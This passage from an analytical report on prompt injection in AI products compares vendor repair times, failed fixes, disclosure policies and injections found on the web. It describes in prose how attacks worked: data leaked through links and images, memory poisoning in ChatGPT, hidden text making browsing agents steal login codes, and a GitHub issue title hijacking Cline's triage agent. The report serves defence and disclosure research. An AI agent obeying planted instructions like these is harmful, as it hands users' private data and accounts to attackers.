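The time a flaw has been known can be very different from the time a product was exposed to it. Antigravity appears 31 months after the first image leak, but Google had released it only that month. Anthropic fixed the leak on its website in July 2023 and in its iPhone app in December 2024, but the app had existed only since May 2024, so it was exposed for at most seven and a half months. In both cases the vendor released a new product with a flaw that was already well known. For most of the other products, nobody has published $v$, the date the product became vulnerable, which may be the launch date or the day the vendor added memory, image display or access to email.

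The date of discovery, $f$, depends heavily on who is looking. In August 2025, Rehberger published roughly one report a day on different AI tools, according to Willison. The reports cluster in that month because he had planned a series, not because the tools had all just become vulnerable. Varonis found four of the seven flaws in the table of pre-filled links, three of them in Microsoft products. A vendor may appear often because researchers tested its products more, and a product may be missing because nobody tested it.

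Publication dates can also give a false impression of who learned from whom. Varonis credits the earlier findings by Tenable and LayerX, but according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, it reported Reprompt to Microsoft on 31 August 2025. That was four days after LayerX privately reported its own finding to Perplexity and about five weeks before The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered that finding. Varonis and LayerX therefore probably found the technique separately. Tenable's advisory may have prompted both reports, since its planned publication date was six to seven weeks earlier, but neither company says so.

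### Attacks on many vendors at once

In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer published a jailbreak that it had tested on many vendors' models. The attacker formats a request to look like a policy file, the structured text developers use to write rules for software, and the model treats the request as replacing its own rules. CPO Magazine's *HiddenLayer Prompt Injection Attack Able to Break the Guardrails* reports that the jailbreak worked on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen.

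The researchers had been working only on ChatGPT and were surprised that the same prompt worked on other models. The prompt needed a small change to one section to work on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and the most extreme requests also needed certain letters replaced with digits on some models. The prompt didn't depend on any particular software around the models, so the shared cause was in the models themselves.

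This case shows how much the interval between the first affected company and the last depends on the method of searching. One team tested all the vendors, so the interval was only as long as the testing took. The magazine gives no success rates, and a jailbreak that works once in many attempts is much less serious than one that works every time. The attack could also extract system prompts, but that doesn't show that an outsider could use it to hijack an agent through an email.

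Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes reports from July 2026 in which four teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days, and argues that all four attacks relied on the same underlying flaw. One of the teams, Manifold Security, found that any extension installed in a browser could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

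That is a flaw in the harness, and the attacker doesn't have to write any instructions for the model. Another of the four attacks involved false entries in an agent's memory. The attacks all involved agents with access to private accounts and the power to act, but they didn't share a technique that spread from one product to the next. The short period shows that several teams were studying agents at the same time.

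An attack from the same month was a closer match to an old technique. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in search results or previously opened pages. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out the user's name by following them, as Willison describes. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Rehberger had leaked text from ChatGPT one character at a time in December 2023, using pictures instead of links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it opens.

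### Who hears about a shared flaw

People who find security flaws normally report them to one company at a time. Rehberger reported the image leak separately to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each decided for itself whether it was serious. This works for a flaw in one product, but when the cause is a common web feature, the finder would have to contact every company that has built a chat window, including many they have never heard of.

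CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass a report to several vendors and then publish one notice with their responses. In April 2025 it published one, VU#667211, about two jailbreaks that worked on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. This process suits flaws in models because only a few companies develop the leading models.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). People who find flaws would fill in a standard report, AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith, and a shared centre would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. They argue this is necessary because a flaw in one general-purpose model often transfers to others. Such a centre could have told Anthropic,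 Google and Mistral about image leaks in April 2023. But it would need to know who builds on which model and which products load images, and no complete list exists.

Telling more recipients about a flaw also makes it harder to keep the flaw secret until everyone has repaired it. This objection is weaker if other people already know about the flaw, as they did in several of these cases. While Tenable was waiting for OpenAI to repair the image check, it learned that Rehberger had published a similar bypass. Another researcher had independently reported the Claude Desktop flaw to Anthropic, and Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the letter-by-letter leak.

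## How long products stay exposed after a report

Vendors have taken between one day and about eight months to fix reported prompt injection flaws, and several of the fixes failed. A working fix on the vendor's own servers protects everyone who uses the service, but other fixes protect users only after a customer installs an update or an application maker switches to a new model.

### Eleven published cases

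The table below shows how many days passed between the first report of each flaw and the repair that the vendor or finder considered complete at the time. Most of the dates come from the people who found the flaws. The security company Radware (2025) dated its report of ShadowLeak, a data leak in ChatGPT, and its *ZombieAgent* gives a full timeline for the flaw that followed. Tenable did the same for ChatGPT's pre-filled links and, in *Gemini Browsing Tool*, for a leak in Gemini.

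The browser maker Brave tested its competitors' browsers. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, and Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes a second flaw in Comet and one in the Fellou browser. The first case in the table is Opera's own account of a flaw in its AI browser, Neon. For EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives only the months, not exact dates.

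| Product and flaw | Reported | Repaired | Days | Published | What changed | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera Neon | – | Same day | 0 | Same week | Not stated | Not known |
| Comet, page summaries | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025 | 19 | 20 August 2025 | Not stated | No |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 50 | 18 September 2025 | ChatGPT stopped altering web addresses | No, bypassed by 26 September |
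| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 | 8 January 2026 | Limits on links found in emails | Not known |
| ChatGPT, pre-filled links | 15 April 2025 | By 11 July 2025 | 87 | July 2025 | Limits on automatic submission | First repair failed |
| 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | June 2025 | Not stated | Similar leak found in 2026 |
| Gemini, browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | Still open on 17 June 2025 | At least 62 | – | Blocked leaks through browsing | Not known |
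| Fellou | 20 August 2025 | None listed | At least 62 | 21 October 2025 | – | – |
| Comet, screenshots | 1 October 2025 | None listed | At least 20 | 21 October 2025 | – | – |
| Gemini, calendar | – | Before publication | – | January 2026 | Not stated | Not known |
| Manus | – | Before publication | – | October 2026 | Not stated | Not known |

Six cases have a known repair time, if EchoLeak counts as between 90 and 150 days, and their median is about 65 days. The earlier case histories include six more: at most 14 days for the image leak on Claude's website, 50 for Vertex AI and 68 for Bing Chat, 135 days for Reprompt, and between seven and nine months for ChatGPT's image leak and CoSnitch. The median of all twelve is about 75 days.

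Both medians leave out flaws that were still open when the record ended, which makes vendors look faster than they are. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps such cases in the calculation for as long as their status is known. It estimates the share of flaws still open after $t$ days as

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

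Each $t_i$ is a number of days at which at least one vendor completed a repair, $d_i$ is the number of repairs completed then, and $n_i$ is the number of flaws known to be open just before. For the nine cases in the table with a number of days, the share still open is 65% after ShadowLeak's repair and 43% after ZombieAgent's, so the median is 81 days. It narrowly stays at 81 if Comet's incomplete August repair is excluded. With only nine cases, one or two more could move the median by weeks.

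### Repairs that failed

Perplexity responded to Brave's first report within two days. The attack Brave reported began with instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, its agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

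Chaikin and Sahib retested a day after Perplexity's first repair and found it incomplete. The flaw seemed closed on 13 August, and they published a week later, but further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the flaw. Both statements could be accurate if Perplexity meant the payload that Brave had demonstrated and Brave meant the technique. In October, a day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem.

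The ShadowLeak attack used a planted email to make Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent, send private data to an attacker. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data never crossed the customer's own network, where security software might have noticed it. Paganini's *ShadowLeak* reproduces a timeline in which OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, which had reported it, and confirmed the fix only on 3 September. The fix came about 50 days after the report and the confirmation came after 77, so a timeline that ends when the finder learns of a fix can overstate how long users were exposed.

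OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opened, which blocked the usual way of attaching private data to an attacker's address. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the fix. The planted email contained a prebuilt link for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them one at a time. To keep the characters in order, the attacker prepared a separate set of links for each position, or $36b$ links for a block of $b$ characters. Rehberger had used the same idea against ChatGPT almost two years earlier.

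Radware (2026) says the new flaw was in the guardrails meant to stop prompt injection. One guardrail barred ChatGPT from using its memory after it had opened a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. A file the user shared with ChatGPT could therefore plant a lasting rule in memory that made ChatGPT open the attacker's email before it answered each message.

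Bugcrowd, the company that handles reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days and passed it on. OpenAI fixed the flaw 77 days later. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware didn't explain how, but Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI restricted the opening of links from emails.

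Of the six repairs with a known time, three failed at least once: Comet's, ShadowLeak's and the one for ChatGPT's pre-filled links. Failure seems rarer in ordinary software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The comparison is rough because researchers retested these AI products unusually hard, and a failed repair gives them something new to publish.

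### Four kinds of repair

Most of the fixes that vendors have explained blocked a route for leaking data. This is often the fastest option because the vendor can add a rule about links or images without changing the model. But the model still follows the planted instructions, so an attacker only needs another way to get the data out.

The Gemini calendar flaw could leak data without a web link, so a rule against leaking data through web addresses would not have stopped it. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, according to The Hacker News. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings in a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies' calendar settings, and gave the user a harmless reply.

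Filters had trouble with the same attack because its instructions looked plausible and became harmful only when Gemini carried them out with its calendar tools (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google had already fixed the flaw behind an earlier calendar invitation attack and was adding several layers of defence against injections, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. Attackers could still use invitations despite these measures.

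A filter can also act too late. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, recognised a plain instruction hidden in an email and warned the user. The security company Salt Labs then disguised a short program using JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the text, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs used a harmless program and reported the flaw through Meta's bounty scheme, and the attack no longer works. Preventing Manus from running code that came from an email would stop other disguises too, which blocking JSFuck alone would not.

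Retraining can make a model less likely to obey planted text, however that text reaches it. OpenAI used retraining to protect Atlas, but none of the accounts behind the table mentions it. Retraining takes more work than adding a rule, so it is better suited to a whole class of attacks than to a single report.

Redesigned permissions limit what a misled model can do. Chaikin and Sahib suggest that a browser should check each planned action against the user's request, ask the user before any sensitive step and keep agent features separate from normal browsing. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to Gmail, so separating agent features from normal browsing would have been enough to interrupt the attack on Comet. ZombieAgent shows that such limits can have gaps, since OpenAI had blocked the use of memory and Gmail in one order but not the other.

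### Who has to act before a repair works

| Repair | What an attacker may still do | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a leak route | Find another way out for the data | Through the vendor's servers, or an update if the fault is in an installed app |
| Updating a filter | Reword or disguise the instructions | At once, if the provider runs the filter |
| Retraining the model | Keep trying, with lower odds | Only in products that adopt the new version |
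| Redesigning permissions | Misuse whatever the agent may still do | Through the vendor's servers or an update, and sometimes a change of settings |

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Even a server-side fix may not reach everyone at once. OpenAI's first fix for pre-filled links was running for 1% of users on 22 April 2025 and for everyone by 30 April. A gradual release lets a vendor notice side effects early, but this one left most users without the fix for up to eight more days. The delay made little difference because the fix turned out not to work.

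Developers who rent a model from a provider can often pin their application to one version, which it uses until they change the setting. Pinning keeps the application's behaviour stable, but the application doesn't benefit from later training against attacks, such as OpenAI's training against GPT-Red. It still benefits from any filter the provider runs in front of every version.

No figures seem to exist for how long applications stay on a pinned model. The closest evidence concerns packages, the ready-made code that projects borrow from others. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language model projects. Of the 33 that had a file listing the package versions they accepted, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability.

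Only nine of the 52 projects had made any change that the researchers could link to a vulnerability. When maintainers updated a package for this reason, half of the updates came within 11 days of the safe version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median understates the group's delay because it excludes projects that never updated. Popular projects made far more of these changes, so a little-known project is more likely to stay exposed.

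Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of exact pins were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of flexible ranges. This doesn't show that pinning is safer, because they counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, although a new installation would normally take the newest version allowed. They also didn't check whether a project used the faulty part of a package. These were ordinary software flaws in the code around models, so the study is better evidence about maintainers' habits than about prompt injection.

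Software on a user's own computer stays exposed after a fix is released, until the user installs it. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, had a flaw in early 2026 that let planted text change hidden settings through commands the editor trusted. Ordinary commands that the user then approved could run the attacker's code, and the fix protected only users who installed it.

Figures for ordinary software suggest how long a fix can take to reach users. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half had the fix after 27 days when updates were silent, and after 41 days when users had to install them. In companies, a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers. If the fix for ZombieAgent had required a manual update and half of users had installed it within 41 days, the other half would still have been exposed 122 days after the report, instead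 of none after 81.

### Repair times in ordinary software

Lbath and colleagues also measured how long vendors take to repair ordinary flaws. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors, who have 120 days to make a repair. For Google's Chrome browser, they counted reports from outside the company.

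| Record | Median days from report to repair |
|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative, each year from 2016 to 2026 | 96–119 |
| Zero Day Initiative, latest quarter | 148 |
| Chrome, 2020–2023 | 50 |
| Chrome, 2025 | 44 |
| Chrome, 2026 | 36–45 |
| Chrome, reports that name an AI system as the finder | 16–26 |
| Prompt injection cases above | 65–81, depending on method |

The latest quarter covers only six weeks and 28 repaired cases, so the rise to 148 days may not last. The yearly medians have hardly changed in a decade, even though the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Like the 65-day figure for prompt injection, they count only repaired flaws.

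Vendors don't appear to repair prompt injection flaws more slowly than other flaws. They were somewhat faster than the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records and slower than Chrome's developers. AI services should be faster to repair, because a vendor can change its own servers without preparing an update for many kinds of computer. But a repair date means less if the same technique works again a few weeks later.

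The way a report arrives may matter more than the type of flaw. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, outside maintainers fixed the flaws in 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Anthropic, for example, sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws by November 2026. The programmes differed in their targets and the severity of the flaws, so the method of reporting may not be the cause. Still, automated attackers can now produce prompt injection reports in large numbers, and small application makers may not keep up, since most makers of email agents did not acknowledge the reports from Wu and colleagues.

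A long wait does more harm if someone else finds the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws in ordinary software each year. At a steady rate, they would rediscover about 1.3% in 81 days. People seem to rediscover prompt injection flaws much more often, as with the link attacks that Varonis and LayerX reported within days of each other.

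AI tools may also be making it common for several people to find the same flaw in ordinary software. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If overlapping discoveries become normal, a vendor that takes 81 days to fix a flaw can't count on secrecy to protect its users.

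### Cases that never become public

Researchers usually wait until a vendor has repaired a flaw before publishing its timeline, so published timelines overrepresent repaired flaws. Brave's October report is an exception, because it published two flaws without listing a repair for either. Willison found in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had not fixed many of the flaws in Rehberger's August 2025 series. Unfixed flaws have no repair time, so a table of repair times omits them.

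Companies may also resolve a report without a public notice. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for injection flaws in AI agents but issued none, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. These flaws often get no CVE number, so customers can't look them up. Flaws that a vendor finds in its own tests have no report date, and the vendor may fix some of them very quickly.

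The people who publish these reports have their own interests. Radware and Tenable sell security products, and a flaw in ChatGPT attracts more attention than one in a little-known assistant. Brave was building its own browsing agent when it tested Comet. Opera described a same-day repair of a flaw it rated as low risk, and vendors have less reason to describe slow repairs. The figures therefore mostly concern well-known products from vendors with security teams. Small application makers probably repair flaws less often and take longer when they do.

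### What vendors accept as a flaw

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%). About 40% offered rewards for reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though about half of the companies that develop models did.

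The table shows how often these policies included or excluded some of the flaws they named.

| Type of flaw | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were more willing to accept flaws defined by the damage they cause than flaws defined by the attack method. For example, an email that makes an assistant forward private messages is a prompt injection, but it also gives a stranger improper access to data. A vendor may take the report more seriously if it demonstrates the data theft than if it describes how the model was misled.

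The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were that the report showed no measurable harm (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five vendors objected that such flaws are hard to reproduce, and two that they can't be patched. OpenAI says in its policy that problems with a model's security are not separate flaws it can fix directly, and it sends reports of them to another channel.

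The title of Piao and colleagues' paper is a phrase that appears in Google's policy. There it refers to abuse risks in general and explains why Google has a separate channel for reporting them. It doesn't mean that Google refuses to act on them. For example, when Tenable reported a leak in Gemini's browsing tool, Google classified it as an abuse risk within a day, paid a reward in June 2025 and later blocked the leak.

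Models are inherently vulnerable to injection, but the damage in most of these cases also depended on features the vendor had chosen to add, such as memory, access to email or the ability to open links. Google and OpenAI eventually restricted those features, which a vendor can do even if it can't fix the model. A vendor that rejects every injection report because the model can't be fixed would miss these repairs.

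A company whose reporting policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies with such policies, including the maker of Cursor, which has repaired injection flaws. Seven companies explicitly rejected all reports about AI. Of the policies that did mention AI flaws, 65% gave an expected response time, compared with 31% of the others, but a company that responds quickly may still take a long time to fix the flaw. The survey ended in August 2025, when policies were changing quickly, so more companies may accept reports about AI now.

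Application makers can't repair flaws in a shared model, so Piao and colleagues recommend that makers either forward reports of these flaws to the model's provider or state publicly which AI services they use.

### What the law requires

The reporting duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

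The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include prompt injection. But these duties begin only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so that flaw would not have triggered the duties.

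Coverage also depends on how the vendor supplies the product. An installed browser such as Comet falls under the Act, and so does any online service from its maker that it needs to run. A chatbot available only as a website probably doesn't, although the same chatbot's phone app might. The reporting duties set no deadline for repairs. They would prevent a vendor from fixing a flaw silently, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, but only if someone had already used the flaw in an attack.

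## Attacks by real adversaries and how soon they use published techniques

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, then reported them to the vendor and published them. Criminals do neither, so evidence about them comes from searches of web pages and email links, and from investigations after break-ins. Up to spring 2026, the searches mostly found pranks, covert advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. The best-documented serious case is the compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, in which the attacker used a researcher's test attack 12 days before the researcher published it.

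### Hidden instructions on web pages

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches and judged 43% to be real instructions to an AI system, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The other matches were mostly harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

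They found another 3,312 with Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. The table sorts all 15,387 by goal. Some have more than one goal, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Goal | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI system's output, usually with nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% |
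| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The malicious share depends on whether one counts site owners who feed nonsense to visiting programs. Khodayari and colleagues class this practice as offensive, but it mainly targeted programs that copy web content, and site operators had placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites. Only 157 injections contained commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database. Of the 13 attempted thefts, nine targeted only the system prompt.

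Google published a similar search in April 2026, using several monthly editions of Common Crawl with two to three billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the results by intent, and then had people check them. Most of the injections it found were pranks, promotion, or attempts to guide or deter AI systems. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so there may have been dozens or thousands.

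Google's search also found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data theft prompts that researchers had published during 2025. Anyone could have copied these prompts, but two to thirteen months after publication they were still not widely used on the public web.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more serious attacks in its own monitoring data. The most common goal was again irrelevant output (28.6%), but 14.2% of the cases were attempts to destroy data and 6.2% were attempts to trigger a payment. One page contained instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. At least a third of the cases had a goal that Unit 42 rates as high or critical in severity.

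These ratings reflect what would happen if the attack worked. A one-line command to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail but gives no total. Its parent company sells protection against such attacks.

The most elaborate case was a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the page. The attacker tried tiny text, invisible characters, encodings and several languages, and labelled these methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

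Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, including attempts at financial fraud and at stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a service. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both the Google and Forcepoint findings and describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents. Such traps still appeared to be rare in October 2025, when about eight pages in a million contained an injection that a keyword search could find.

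### How many could have worked

Of these groups, only Khodayari and colleagues measured whether models obeyed the injections they had found. They chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's text, but 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden from human readers. The small models obeyed most often, at 8.0% on plain text. The two commercial models obeyed in five of 800 runs. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but obeyed it anyway.

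The rate may be higher for instructions that a model actually reads. About half of the injections in the collection were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Converting a page to plain text normally discards the headers, so in some runs the model may never have seen the instruction. Some models also failed on long inputs before producing an answer. On the other hand, nobody tested whether an injection could make an agent send money, which is much harder than getting a model to add an odd sentence to a summary.

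A low success rate can still matter on a busy page. If agents visited a page 10,000 times and each visit had an independent 0.6% chance of a successful attack, about 60 attacks would succeed. But the attacker would need a page that thousands of agents read, and those agents would need to have something worth stealing.

### Planted recommendations

Ordinary companies have used prompt injection for promotion rather than theft. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes buttons on web pages that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

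Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than known criminals. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory.

Microsoft didn't say how many links it had examined, how many people had clicked or how many assistants had stored the instruction. Its count of companies is probably too low, because most of these buttons are on websites and Microsoft counted only links that also appeared in email. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

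The report came out about seven months after Tenable published its advisory on pre-filled links in ChatGPT. That gap isn't a reliable measure of how fast the technique spread, because such links are a normal feature of many assistants and a marketer could have thought of this use without reading security research. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including a free software package and website plugins, which site owners can use without knowing what prompt injection is. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI systems.

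### The Cline compromise

The attack on Cline is a better test of how soon attackers use published techniques, because the researcher who found the flaw, the company and an outside investigator each published a timeline. Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort issues, the problem reports that users post on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands.

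*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could steal the passwords for releasing Cline to the public. The harness copied each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so a title could contain instructions. Those instructions could make the agent install the attacker's software, which could then plant files in a store that Cline's automated jobs shared. One of those jobs published a new test version every night and had the release passwords. When it loaded the planted files, the attacker could steal the passwords.

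Claude followed the attacker's command in all of Khan's trials on a copy of the project, whereas attacks on the same model in the Arena had succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The harness probably explains much of the difference, since it placed a stranger's text among the developer's instructions, where little marked it as untrusted. The text also presented the command as a step the agent had to complete before it could do its job, which was also the automated attackers' most successful strategy.

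Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without success. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that the tests were visible there from 2 January. On 28 January, an unknown account posted an issue on the real project with a title very similar to the one in Khan's tests, naming the same invented helper program. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

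Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February, and published on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its passwords. But it deleted the wrong password for npm, the service developers use to install the command-line version of Cline. On 17 February, someone used the password that was still valid to publish an altered version, which stayed available for about eight hours.

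| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Attack on the real project | 27 days |
| Test attacks visible to the public | Attack on the real project | 26 days |
| Attack on the real project | Khan's article | 12 days |
| Private report | Removal of the agent | 39 days |
| Khan's article | Removal of the agent | Under an hour |
| Khan's article | Altered version published | 8 days |
| Private report | Stolen password revoked | 47 days |

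Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. But the injection came before Khan's article, so the eight days do not measure how quickly attackers adopt a published technique. Waiting longer to publish would not have prevented the injection, and the later release was possible only because a password stolen earlier still worked. Publication got Cline to remove the vulnerable agent the same day, after private messages had failed for 39 days.

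The one gap in the evidence is that nobody has publicly shown that whoever opened the January issue also stole the password and released the altered version. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but not a certain one, while Bargury is highly confident that the same person was responsible.

Bargury also thinks this person was probably hunting for bug bounties rather than running a criminal campaign. The day before, the account had attacked a New Relic test project set up for people looking for flaws. The altered version of Cline only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and a researcher at Endor Labs rated the impact as low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Still, the attacker changed software on strangers' computers without permission and could have installed something harmful just as quickly.

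The attack came 27 days after the private report. Repairs typically took 65 to 81 days in the cases with published timelines, so a vendor working at that pace would also have been too late. This is only one case, and the target was unusually exposed. The test attacks were public and named the target, Khan's tool for planting the files was free to download, and Aikido Security had published the general pattern of the mistake, so the attacker had little left to invent.

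### How attacks get passed around

Copying is also common among the crude injections on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections they found by wording, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 sites. Almost exactly the same number of sites carried an injection in a particular header, so most of these probably came from a single operator or a shared server setting. An injection found on many sites may therefore be the work of very few people.

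Injections tend to stay on a page once they are added. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Page owners usually can't tell whether the text works, so they have little reason to update or remove it. Old payloads can therefore remain common long after the best models have stopped following them.

*PrompTrend* (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks based on psychological manipulation worked better than technical exploits, and few attacks transferred well from one model to another. Someone who copies a payload from a forum therefore can't count on it working on a different model, though the idea behind it may still be useful.

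The collection is probably better evidence about jailbreaks and direct injection than about planted emails, because people on forums mostly attack chatbots they are using themselves. The attacks were also tested at one point in time. Measuring how quickly they spread or stop working would require retesting the same attacks every few weeks and recording when each one appeared in a new community.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. That would be a change from the amateur experiments that Google had described four months earlier. A toolkit shows that someone expects buyers or victims, but it isn't evidence of a successful attack. If these tools generate a new message for each target, as researchers' automated attackers do, the limited transfer of individual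 payloads would matter much less.

### Why monitoring misses attacks

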